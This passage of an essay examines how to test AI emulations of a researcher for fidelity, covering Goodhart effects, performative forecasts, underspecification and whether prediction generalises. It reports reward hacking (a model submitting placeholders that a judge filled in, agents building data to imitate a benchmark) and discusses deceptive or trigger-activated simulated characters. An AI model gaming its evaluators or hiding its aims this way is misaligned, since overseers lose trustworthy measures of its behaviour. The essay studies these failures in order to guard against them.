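Causal Goodhart happens when the team changes something that correlates with fidelity but doesn't cause it. Suppose the best emulations use Brandvik's favourite terms more often than the others because the team trained them on more of her papers, from which they also learned more about how she chooses experiments. The team notices the pattern and instructs every emulation to use her terms. The forecasts now look more like her abstracts and score higher, but the emulations have learned nothing more about how she chooses experiments, so the terms are no longer a useful sign of fidelity.

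Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests with correlated results. If a teacher drills the general test-taking skills that help with both, the correlation is likely to weaken. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long, but a model rewarded for length will write longer answers without making them more informative.

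Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Debate as Reward*, where they trained a model to propose research ideas. They rewarded the model whenever a judge decided that its idea matched a real paper's abstract. In some training runs the model produced excessively long ideas, and in others it produced ideas that were vague or full of irrelevant detail.

### When the model aims at the score

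Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. An emulation is in the same position as the breeders if its training rewards the score and it can find an easier way to get the score than imitating Brandvik.

Salimi and colleagues found that their model began to submit placeholders, along the lines of "the answer goes here", instead of ideas. The judge had the research question and the real abstract, so it filled in the missing idea while reasoning, compared its own idea with the abstract and declared a match. The model got full reward without proposing anything. Salimi and colleagues call this intentional, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, so the model could have produced a placeholder by accident and then repeated it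 because it worked, which would distort the score just as much.

Reading the emulation's reasoning doesn't necessarily expose the problem. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) aimed to train a model to reason about two ideas before predicting which would do better. With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to earn the reward while leaving its reasoning incomplete, so it first needed training on examples of complete reasoning. Such training can teach a model to write arguments in the right style, but if a team trained an emulation this way on Brandvik's notes, its Brandvik-like reasoning would not be independent evidence of fidelity.

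More capable agents can also cheat in ways that are harder to explain as accidents. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported excluding 2.4% of their AI agents' results for cheating, including some where the agents had built training data to imitate the benchmark.

A rare trick can do a lot of damage when a team keeps only the top-scoring emulations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call a Goodhart effect weak if pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, and strong if it does harm. They prove that which one occurs depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. If the holdout score is never more than a few points too high, the top-scoring emulation will still be fairly faithful. But if one emulation in 200 uses something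 like the placeholder trick, it will come first, and the team will choose it over emulations whose scores come from predicting Brandvik.

### Training a model to resemble future papers

Despite these failures, training on resemblance to later papers has taught models more than how to fool the judge.

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model to read summaries of two papers and predict the main insight of a later paper that built on both. A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight, and that score was the reward for reinforcement learning. The model trained on about 10,000 papers about language from before July 2023 and was tested on about 7,500 later papers from eight fields. It scored about 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model, and it also improved in fields it hadn't trained on.

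The ideas also seem to have improved in ways that the reward didn't measure directly. Human raters found them conceptually clearer than the same model's ideas before training. A separate model, built to predict which of two abstracts will attract more citations, ranked them higher in 68% of comparisons. There would be no particular reason to expect either result from a model that had learned only to exploit one judge. Still, neither result proves that the ideas were good, since a clear idea can be wrong and the citation model is only another proxy.

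Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models to write research proposals from a research question and up to five earlier papers. For training examples, they reconstructed proposals from papers published in 2024, along with reasoning that might have led to them. They then compared the models' new proposals with papers from 2025 and kept the similarity score of the closest match. They didn't use this score as a reward during training. Training raised the average score of their largest model from 63.0 to 69.7, a gain of 10.6%.

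Graduate students with reviewing experience preferred the trained model's proposals to those of the same model without the training. The trained model's proposals won 25 comparisons against proposals derived from real papers, lost 25 and tied 10. This is the strongest evidence that training for resemblance can improve the research itself.

Their practical demonstration is much weaker. A coding agent carried out one of the proposals, a new way of prompting a model to solve problems. Wang and colleagues report a 4.17% gain on a set of competition mathematics questions, which is 50 correct answers out of 100 instead of 48. The new method used about 14 model calls per problem, while the best alternative used five. On a set of logic problems, the new method got 88% correct and that alternative got 92%.

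Salimi and colleagues also got better ideas by using a judge that accepted fewer false matches. Experts labeled 177 proposed ideas as matching or not matching a real abstract. With a single language model as the judge, 15% of the ideas it accepted were not real matches. The team replaced it with two models that debate the match and a third that decides, and this panel accepted no false matches on the same 177 ideas. Experts then rated the trained model's ideas above those of competing systems for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness.

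The perfect result on the 177 ideas probably overstates the panel's accuracy, though. Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty sets of instructions for the judge and measured their refinements on the same labelled ideas. The final panel was therefore selected for doing well on those ideas, much like the best of 200 emulations, and it would probably accept some false matches on new ones.

None of these projects imitated a particular person, so the improvement was in capability. Brandvik's emulation might even become less faithful to her as its ideas improved, for example if training on thousands of good papers stopped it from repeating her mistake with data splits.

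Wang and colleagues accept that a model trained only to make its output resemble later papers will drift towards mainstream work, and they recommend combining this objective with others that reward novelty or diversity. The drift is a serious problem for an emulation because training could raise its average score while removing whatever ability it had to produce the rare insights that made the original researcher worth copying.

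### When Brandvik reads her own forecast

In all of these cases, the target papers already existed. A team could avoid some of the problems by having the emulation predict papers that Brandvik hasn't written yet. IdeaForecastBench recommends freezing forecasts before the target papers appear, since no model can have memorized a paper that doesn't exist. But this creates a new problem if Brandvik sees the forecasts.

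Suppose the emulation lists ten papers the researcher might write over the next few years. Without seeing the list, she would write three of them. She reads it, likes four of the other ideas and writes those as well, so the emulation scores seven out of ten, partly because it influenced her. From the score alone, the team can't distinguish this emulation from one that understood her well enough to predict seven papers without influencing her.

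This can happen without anyone cheating, because Brandvik may find the list useful or hear about one of the ideas from a colleague who read it. If the team then trains the emulation on her new papers, it will learn partly from its own suggestions. If the team also rewards it for correct forecasts, it will earn the most reward for the forecasts she finds most persuasive. She might also become easier to predict in general, since Ajith and colleagues found that simulated papers were less varied than real ones.

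*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces concern about AI systems whose predictions change the outcome back to at least 2017. The usual way to get honest probabilities from a forecaster is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on these rules assumes forecasts don't affect outcomes.

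A short calculation shows what goes wrong without that assumption. Let p be the probability that the emulation gives to a certain paper. Under a standard proper rule, the penalty is (1 − p)² if Brandvik writes the paper and p² if she doesn't. Suppose that confident forecasts influence her, so the true chance that she writes it is 0.3 + 0.6p. A forecast of 0.75 is then exactly right, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75, and its expected penalty is:

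0.75(0.25)² + 0.25(0.75)² ≈ 0.19

If the emulation gives a probability of 1 instead, the chance rises to 0.9 and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 1² = 0.1. The emulation gets a better score for false certainty because its prediction makes her more likely to write the paper.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposes rules that work together with audits. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can make the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. It also proves that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible outcomes, such as which paper Brandvik will write next.

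The simplest solution is to keep the forecasts from her until she has published. But then she can't work with the emulation, which is one of the main benefits of having one. A compromise is to seal a random half of the forecasts, let her read the rest and score only the sealed ones. Persuading her then doesn't directly raise the emulation's score, but an idea she reads in one forecast may still lead her to a paper described in a sealed one. The team could also audit her notes to see where each project came from, but people often forget where they first came across an idea.

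### Defences and what they cost

After choosing the best of 200 emulations, the team's most reliable way to check that the winner wasn't just lucky is to test it alone on ten new papers. If it was lucky and its true hit rate is 30%, it will average three hits and have about a 1% chance of getting seven or more again.

A good emulation can also fail on the second batch. If the team requires at least six hits out of ten, an emulation with a true rate of 30% will pass about 5% of the time, but one with a true rate of 60% will fail about 37% of the time. Brandvik also takes more than three years to write ten papers. The team has to accept the result, because if the winner fails and the team tries the runner-up on the same ten papers, then the third, it is selecting on noise again.

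This is why someone outside the team should hold the target papers, test one final emulation on them and report its score. The papers should be used only once, because the team could use even a total score to adjust the emulation. This means the team can't learn from its mistakes on the papers that matter most. It can partly make up for this by developing its method on other researchers, comparing all 200 versions on their papers and applying only the best method to Brandvik. Her papers are then a fair test, although the method that works best for other people may not work best for her.

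Another defence is to keep the final scoring rule out of training. He-Yueya and colleagues did this by using one model as the judge during training and another for the final evaluation. Both were Gemini models from Google, so they might have had similar weaknesses. The researchers also used a Qwen judge, which ranked the trained model first too, but by a smaller margin. A separate judge protects against tricks that work on only one model, but it does less against vagueness, which can impress any judge, including a human. Human experts would at least catch a placeholder, but they are slow and expensive, and Brandvik may not be the best judge of forecasts about herself.

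The team can also penalize vagueness, for example by comparing each forecast with 64 papers that other lie-detection researchers published in the same year. If a forecast matches Brandvik's paper but would also match 32 of the others, it scores only −log₂(32/64) = 1 bit. If it would match only one of the others, it scores 6 bits.

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) offers a more thorough version, which measures in bits how much help a model needs to work out a hidden paper's idea. The model can ask multiple-choice questions about the paper, but it must first give each possible answer a probability. A second model with access to the paper picks an answer, and the surprisal of that answer is added to the first model's total, so less likely answers add more bits. In the paper's illustration, the model gives computer vision a probability of 0.30 as the hidden paper's field, so learning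 that this is right adds 1.74 bits. After three answers totalling 7.38 bits, it describes the hidden paper's idea correctly.

If a model needs K bits of hints to reach the right idea, and the judge is certain to accept that idea, the same model would reach a matching idea without hints with a probability of at least 2^(−K). For 7.38 bits, that is about 1 in 167. The earlier tests that supplied a paper's references gave the model hints like these without counting them.

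Vague answers help a model little here, because the stricter of the two judges accepts an idea only if it identifies both the central object of the research and how it works. On 87 deep-learning papers from 2026, the best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits, which means its chance of producing such an idea unaided is at least about 1 in 10²¹. The true chance could be much higher, since this figure is a lower limit and depends on how well the model asks questions. The result still differs greatly from a Hit@5 of 0.949, mostly because this test asks for one particular paper instead of anything in a pool that averages 313.

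A penalty for vagueness can also be gamed, because an emulation can add invented details to look precise, as the model that Salimi and colleagues trained sometimes did. The penalty can also be unfair to a faithful emulation. If Brandvik herself didn't know at the end of 2024 which of five experiments she would run, the emulation should spread its probability over all five. The team should score those probabilities, so that the emulation isn't forced to choose between a vague statement and a false one.

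With only three target papers, the team can't use all of these defences for Brandvik. The most important is to set at least one paper aside before comparing emulations, even though one paper is very little evidence. A high score on a test the team has used 200 times may be weaker evidence than a modest score on a paper nobody has used. Even without gaming, a score would cover only the cases in the test, and an emulation that matches Brandvik on all of them can still differ from her on another kind of problem.

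## What a pass shows about cases outside the test

Suppose the team now runs the test properly. It fixes a rule in advance for choosing papers that are hard to predict, waits until Brandvik has published five that qualify, and has someone outside the team hold them. It submits one emulation, once, and the emulation predicts all five. This is about as good a result as a test of one person can give. But the lab wants to use the emulation on problems Brandvik never got to.

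### Three explanations for five hits

Three kinds of emulation could have produced this result:

- A trend follower only continues Brandvik's publication record. Suppose it hits 30% of hard targets.
- A narrow emulation does what Brandvik would do on problems near her record, but not on distant ones. Suppose it hits 60% of hard targets.
- A wide emulation does what Brandvik would do on any problem. It also hits 60%, because the targets all lie near enough to her record for wide and narrow emulations to behave alike.

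The figure is 60% and not 100% because Brandvik herself could not have predicted all of her later papers.

Before the test, the team gives each kind of emulation a probability, called its prior. To apply Bayes' rule, the team then multiplies each prior by the chance that this kind of emulation would get five hits out of five, and divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

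| Kind of emulation | Prior | Chance of five hits | Prior × chance | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend follower | 0.5 | 0.3⁵ = 0.00243 | 0.00122 | 3% |
| Wide | 0.2 | 0.6⁵ = 0.07776 | 0.01555 | 39% |
| Narrow | 0.3 | 0.6⁵ = 0.07776 | 0.02333 | 58% |

The test was worth running because it nearly eliminated the trend follower and almost doubled the probability that the emulation is wide. But all of that increase came from the drop in the trend follower's probability. The odds of wide against narrow stayed at 2 to 3, because both kinds were equally likely to get five hits. More hits of the same sort wouldn't help much. After ten out of ten, the probability of a wide emulation would be just under 40%, and no number of such hits could raise it above 40%.

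The conclusion therefore depends on the prior. Suppose a defender of emulations and a sceptic both start with a 0.5 probability that the emulation is a trend follower, but divide the remaining 0.5 differently between the other two kinds. Suppose also that, on a problem very different from those in the record, a wide emulation has a 60% chance of doing what Brandvik would do, and each of the other kinds has a 10% chance.

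| Who | Prior for wide | Prior for narrow | Wide after five hits | Chance of a match far from the record, before the test | The same chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 0.4 | 0.1 | 78% | 30% | 49% |
| Team | 0.2 | 0.3 | 39% | 20% | 29% |
| Sceptic | 0.05 | 0.45 | 10% | 12.5% | 15% |

The defender and the sceptic accept the same result and do the same arithmetic, but they disagree more after the test than before it. The sceptic is being consistent, because someone who thinks that most good predictors of Brandvik are narrow should expect a good predictor to be narrow.

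Choosing hard targets helps a little with this, because narrow emulations can stop matching Brandvik at different distances from her record. Suppose a third of the team's prior for narrow emulations is on ones that match her only on routine sequels and would correctly predict just 30% of surprising papers. Five correct predictions of surprising papers nearly rule these out as well, raising the probability of a wide emulation from 39% to 48%. The rest of the narrow prior is on emulations that stop matching Brandvik somewhere beyond her most surprising paper, so none of her papers can count against them.

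So the useful question is what the prior should be, and both sides have arguments and experiments to offer.

### What it takes to predict a person

The case for a high prior on wide fidelity starts with how much an emulation has to model to predict a paper well. A paper records only the end of a process. Brandvik's results section also depended on the experiments she dropped, what she knew about her data and what she hoped to show. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that a language model trained to predict the next word has to model the thoughts behind the text. He credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the point that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that cause it.

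He asks the reader to imagine someone making up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", which takes no effort. But a mind that could read the first three words and everything the speaker has ever posted, then give "mongo" a 20% probability of coming next, would have to understand the speaker extremely well. Predicting text can therefore be much harder than producing it.

The argument gets stronger as the predictions become more varied. An emulation could match Brandvik's abstracts by learning her favourite phrases, but those phrases wouldn't help it predict which of her students' results she will distrust, how she will review a rival's paper, or when she will abandon a project. A model of what she believes and wants would help with all of these. If the emulation does well on all of them, a natural explanation is that it has learned such a model.

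*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a system trained only to predict can still learn how things work, contrary to a common objection, because people are predictors in the same sense that language models are. According to predictive coding, a theory of the brain, the brain learns by constantly predicting what the senses will deliver next, and people still come to understand the world. This comparison removes a bad reason for a low prior, but it doesn't show how much a particular predictor has understood.

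Yudkowsky himself thinks it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking the way humans do, because predicting humans is a different and harder task than being one. That conclusion is awkward for the defenders. He points out that someone can predict how a flint will chip without resembling flint. He also compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess that person's mistakes and play them on stage, though she isn't as error-prone herself.

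Brandvik's emulation might therefore know that she will split her data at random because it has learned this about her, not because it reasons as she does. This makes no difference on a familiar problem, but on an unfamiliar one the emulation has to work out what she would do from its theory of her, and any gap in that theory makes it less faithful. If the theory is good enough, the emulation could still be faithful across a wide range of problems. But the defender can't assume that it will keep agreeing with Brandvik on the grounds that the two think in the same way.

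Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought this last step was too quick. One objected that training on a prediction task doesn't determine what sort of system results. I think they are right, and the same objection weakens the defender's use of the argument. Predicting Brandvik almost perfectly might require a model of her thoughts, but the emulation didn't predict her that well. It hit 60% of the targets, or at best five out of five on a coarse scale, and there may be much simpler ways to do that.

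### Habits, simplicity and track records

Defenders can also argue that Brandvik brings the same habits to new problems as to old ones. If she likes cheap experiments, distrusts theory and forgets to check her data splits, she will do the same on a problem nobody has met. An emulation that has picked up these habits should keep them too, since nothing about the new problem would remove them.

This seems right but incomplete, because a person has many habits, and the record mostly shows which ones the person follows on the problems it covers. Brandvik likes both quick experiments and a clear measure of success. In thirty papers about labelled statements she never had to choose between the two, so an emulation could have both habits and still weigh them differently than she would.

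Five hits on varied papers are poor evidence that an emulation relies on a patchwork of tricks, because a single general method can be a simpler explanation. Suppose that the prior probability of an explanation halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. Five separate tricks, one for each paper, need 60 bits at 12 bits each. If a single general method covers all five papers in 45 bits, its prior is 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as high.

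But a narrow emulation could follow one compact rule instead of a patchwork. The rule might be "find the weakest point in the last experiment, fix it and measure the accuracy again", which works only where there are labelled statements. If that rule takes 30 bits, simplicity favours it over the general method by the same factor of 33,000. Simplicity supports the shortest rule that fits the record. Whether that rule is also Brandvik's whole way of working depends on how varied her record is.

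The most practical argument is that people already trust track records. A lab that hired Brandvik to work on an unprecedented problem would be relying on her thirty papers on other problems. It wouldn't first ask her to prove that her judgement generalises, so it may seem unfair to ask this of her emulation.

A good record is weaker grounds for trusting an emulation than for trusting a human researcher, for two reasons. A lab that hires Brandvik knows she will go on behaving like herself, so her record only has to be evidence of how good her work will be. The record of an emulation of her also has to be evidence that it will go on behaving like her. Employers have also watched many people move from familiar work to unfamiliar work, so they have some idea of how often a good record carries over. Nobody has comparable experience with emulations. A defender can fairly say that this experience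 will come with use, but until it does, a lab can't simply assume that the human success rate applies to emulations.

### Equal scores from different models

Experiments support the case against trusting the emulation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied training procedures that could return many different models with equally good scores on held-out data. They call such a procedure underspecified. The models they studied are old now, but their simplest example shows that the problem doesn't depend on the technology.

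In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. Infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Forecasters can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Two forecasters using these pairs of values would make the same predictions for the first few weeks, so they would get the same score on a holdout test covering those weeks. But the first would predict that about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak, and the second would predict about 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs of forecasts that fit the early data identically but have peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

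The researchers then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies scored nearly the same, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the photographs were heavily pixelated, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

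Another of their tests used photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The copies had similar overall accuracy, around 26%, but two copies chosen at random gave different labels to 51% of these photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Similar average accuracy therefore doesn't show that copies will agree on an individual answer, which is what a lab relies on when it asks an emulation about one important problem.

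D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from bad training data, using the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the ink helps any model score well on such pictures. When a training procedure is underspecified, one of the models it could produce may have learned exactly the right thing, but the score can't show which one. Similarly, a wide emulation of Brandvik may well be among the ones the team could have built.

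The defender can point to a larger classifier in the same research, which was first trained on a much bigger collection of images. It correctly identified 52% of the objects in unusual settings, and its copies disagreed on 25% of those photographs, half as often as the smaller classifier's copies. Better models with broader training may therefore reduce this kind of divergence. They don't eliminate it, because the larger classifier's copies still disagreed more often on these photographs than on ordinary ones, where the rate was only 9%.

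### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict almost perfectly without learning the law behind what it predicts. The clearest case is the simulated-planet experiment discussed earlier. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the bodies over time. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

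The researchers reasoned that a model which had learned Newton's mechanics should learn other Newtonian quantities quickly. They showed it 1% of the true gravitational forces on the planets of our own solar system and had it predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search found cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. For each of four other samples, it found a different wrong formula. The search itself worked, because it recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

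The same researchers studied models that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and nearly always proposed legal ones. When the researchers trained one of these models to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. The model had kept as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. A narrow emulation might likewise keep as much of Brandvik as it needs to predict her next paper.

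Small models that have seen only coordinates or moves are limited evidence about large language models, which have read about physics, Brandvik's field and how people behave. But the orbit experiment does show that a model can score nearly perfectly on new cases of the same kind and still fail on a closely related task. This gives the sceptic a good reason not to set the prior for narrow emulations near zero, though it doesn't show how high that prior should be for emulations of people.

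*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), the first of two follow-ups from that year, traced part of the failure to how the original model received positions. Each coordinate was given as one of 7,000 separate codes, and the model began training with no information about which codes stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how much of the preceding orbit the model received as input.

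A model given 100 past positions learned to represent the shape of the orbit, and the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler also described planetary motion as an ellipse, before Newton explained it. A model given only the last two positions had too little information to fit an ellipse, and the researchers could read the gravitational force from its activity just as precisely. So a modest change to the set-up can lead a predictor to represent the force behind the motion.

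This result supports the defender by showing that prediction sometimes leads to the underlying mechanism. But the sceptic can point out that the model with the ellipses predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise. A team that chose between the two models by their scores would have picked the one that represented the force less exactly. The ellipse also supports the point about simplicity, since it is a compact rule that fits every orbit in the data.

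Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model with the mechanism could handle cases far outside its training. But their evidence concerns what they could read from the models' activity, and Vafa and colleagues warn that a quantity can be readable from a model without affecting what the model does.

The second follow-up, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), tested a related distinction with videos of pendulums and springs. Models were trained to predict one step ahead and then run for 400 steps with no further observations. An ordinary model's typical error in a pendulum's angle was about 50 degrees. Another version learned equations of motion, whose general form physicists had supplied, and used them to generate each step. Its typical error was about 13 degrees. Long forecasts improved when the model used the physics to produce its predictions, but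 a model could get better at reporting a physical quantity without getting better at long forecasts.

That finding suggests that an emulation might describe Brandvik's way of working very accurately when asked, but not use it when choosing an experiment. The remedy that worked for pendulums isn't available here because it needs equations of motion, which nobody has for a researcher.

### Predictors that did generalise

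Language models do sometimes apply what they learn in new contexts, though failures get more attention in this debate. Vafa and colleagues cite studies in which language models pieced together a fact that no single training document stated, then used it in other tasks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) relies on a similar ability: a model learns statements from its training text and acts on them in quite different contexts. If Brandvik's blog mentions that she never trusts a result from a single dataset, an emulation might apply that rule to a problem the blog never discusses. A wide emulation would need this kind of transfer, and a language model is much better suited to show it than a model of planets.

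Vafa and colleagues also mention a network that recovered the law of gravity from orbits after its designers built in Newton's laws of motion. Christou and colleagues found that some of their methods helped a model apply what it had learned about the direction of the force to stretched orbits and heavier stars, but not to every change they tried.

The automated alignment researchers described on Anthropic's alignment blog found training methods that also worked on a benchmark the researchers hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one they had worked with. This is encouraging evidence that AI can do useful research, but it doesn't show that an emulation matches Brandvik, because a training method can work on a larger model whether or not Brandvik would have thought of it.

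Given these results, the sceptic should no longer treat a wide emulation as nearly impossible. Considering the failures as well, I am closer to the team's prior than to either of the others, but with little confidence, because most of the evidence comes from models of things much simpler than a person.

### The philosopher and his model

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes an attempt to imitate the philosopher Daniel Dennett by fine-tuning GPT-3 on his works. The researchers asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. People then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

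Random guessing would score 20% on average. The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to score about 80%, but the experts scored 51%. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing.

The result is impressive for a model from 2020, but the experts' 51% success rate can make the model look better than it was, because Dennett's answer had to beat the most convincing of four machine answers. Suppose an expert's choice works like a lottery in which each machine answer has one ticket and Dennett's has w. A success rate of 51% means that w/(w + 4) = 0.51, so w is about 4.2. With only one machine answer to compare, the expert would pick Dennett's about 81% of the time.

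The questions were also about Dennett's own themes and the answers were short, conditions in which being able to imitate someone's style helps most. Some of the machine's answers sounded like Dennett but were far from his views, so even experts can wrongly assume that an answer in someone's style reflects that person's opinions.

This experiment matters to the argument about emulations mainly because the model was so weak. GPT-3 could barely reason by today's standards and couldn't have carried on Dennett's research, yet its answers to familiar questions were close enough to his to mislead people who had spent years reading him. A model can therefore closely resemble Dennett on questions close to those he had written about without having whatever let him handle new ones. A modern emulation might have much more of that ability, but the resemblance wouldn't show it.

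### Which Brandvik is the model playing?

There is one more way for a narrow emulation to arise, which is peculiar to language models. In 2022 Adam Jermyn, who later worked with Hubinger on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, described it in *Conditioning Generative Models*. He imagined a language model that continues an interview with Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher". Alice does well on a benchmark of alignment research tasks. Several different characters could have produced that result:

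- Aligned Alice is a capable researcher who really wants to help.
- Deceptive Alice wants something else entirely and is playing along until she can get it.
- Confused Alice believes she is the best researcher in the world, but is only overconfident and happened to do well on this benchmark.

All three Alices fit the good score. Telling them apart requires evidence that is more likely with one Alice than with another, and Jermyn looked for ways to add it. He suggested guarding against Confused Alice with a prompt that includes her proofs of 132 theorems. The proofs make it less likely that she is bluffing, to the extent that people who are good at mathematics are also good at alignment. He also suggested testing for Deceptive Alice by describing a world in which an AI with hostile aims would gain by showing them openly, and seeing whether she does.

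Jermyn admitted that neither method is complete. An Alice who does harm only in subtle ways would get through. So would one who behaves well until a scrambling function turns the date into a code with a certain ending. He thought such characters become less likely the stranger they are, but called this just an intuition. This is the defender's argument from simplicity again. It works well against the strange Alices, but it doesn't help against confused Alice because she isn't strange.

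Naming a real person with thirty papers and a blog rules out most of the characters who might fit "the world's best alignment researcher". Still, more than one character could have predicted Brandvik's five papers. The model might be playing Brandvik, or it might be playing a bright student who has read everything she wrote and asks what she would normally do. The student would do as well as Brandvik on the test, and might do better because the student is more consistent. But if Brandvik decided her normal approach was useless, she would abandon it and the student would keep following it.

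The emulation's character might also change with the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* uses "alignment prior" to mean the distribution of good and bad behaviour that a model draws on when someone asks it to play a particular character. It raises the concern that a model trained on many stories about dangerous AI may be more likely to misbehave when playing an AI assistant. An emulation of a human plays a different role, but its behaviour also depends on what the training text associates with a situation. Researchers write most of the text about lie-detection experiments, while novelists write some of the text about outwitting a superhuman machine. An emulation that accurately imitated Brandvik on probes could therefore start to behave more like a fictional character when the lab described such a machine.

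Something like this happened on a small scale in the model trained on the poisoned fish recipes, where a single mention of fishing was enough to bring out harmful answers. An unprecedented alignment problem would differ from Brandvik's papers in many more ways than that, and some of those differences would matter more than others.

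## Whether any past case can stand for an alignment problem that is new in kind

If a change of problem can change how an emulation behaves, the team should test the emulation on a problem that was as foreign to the work before it as the honesty of a superhuman system is to Brandvik's thirty papers. It has to be a past problem, because only those have known outcomes. A famous problem does not qualify just because nobody could solve it for a long time, since a problem of a familiar kind can also go unsolved for a century.

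### Unsolved for 167 years

The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from this sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers for which its defining sum has no finite value. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of the function's zeros, apart from a set that is easy to list, have real part 1/2. If true, this would limit how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

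On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. This one came with a four-page note and no paper, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

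The standard for success existed before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, more than a year earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

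Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own checks found no errors either. His readable guide to the proof was still a 265-page draft, and it relied on thirteen hypotheses that it stated but didn't prove. Mathematicians could therefore be sure the proof was right before they had a full explanation of it in ordinary mathematical language.

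The proof shows that AI can solve some of the hardest problems people have ever stated. It also contains new ideas, which the Lean and Mathlib communities hope mathematicians will now explain. So a problem can be hard and need an original solution without being new in kind. This one was familiar because everybody agreed on what would count as solving it and could check an answer.

The proof, like a rediscovery of general relativity, is not evidence of fidelity. Riemann didn't find a proof, so an emulation of him that also failed to find one might be more faithful to him than Claude is.

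AI's successes in alignment research have so far also been on familiar kinds of problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that its agents' results, all on measurable failures, may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A comment on *Could we automate AI alignment research* similarly describes the work as "easy mode" if it consists of spending millions of hours extending something people already know how to do, and as much harder if nobody knows what a solution should look like.

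### What could make the problem new, and the nearest precedents

An alignment problem might lack an agreed standard of success, as Brandvik's would if nobody could label a superhuman system's statements. Scientists faced a similar problem when they had to decide which thermometers were accurate before anyone had an accurate one to compare them with, as the historian Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In the 1840s, Victor Regnault made progress by reasoning that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well. Brandvik could likewise check whether several lie detectors agree. This is only a partial precedent for working without labels, because thermometers can agree and still all be wrong, and a smart system might learn to fool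 every detector at once.

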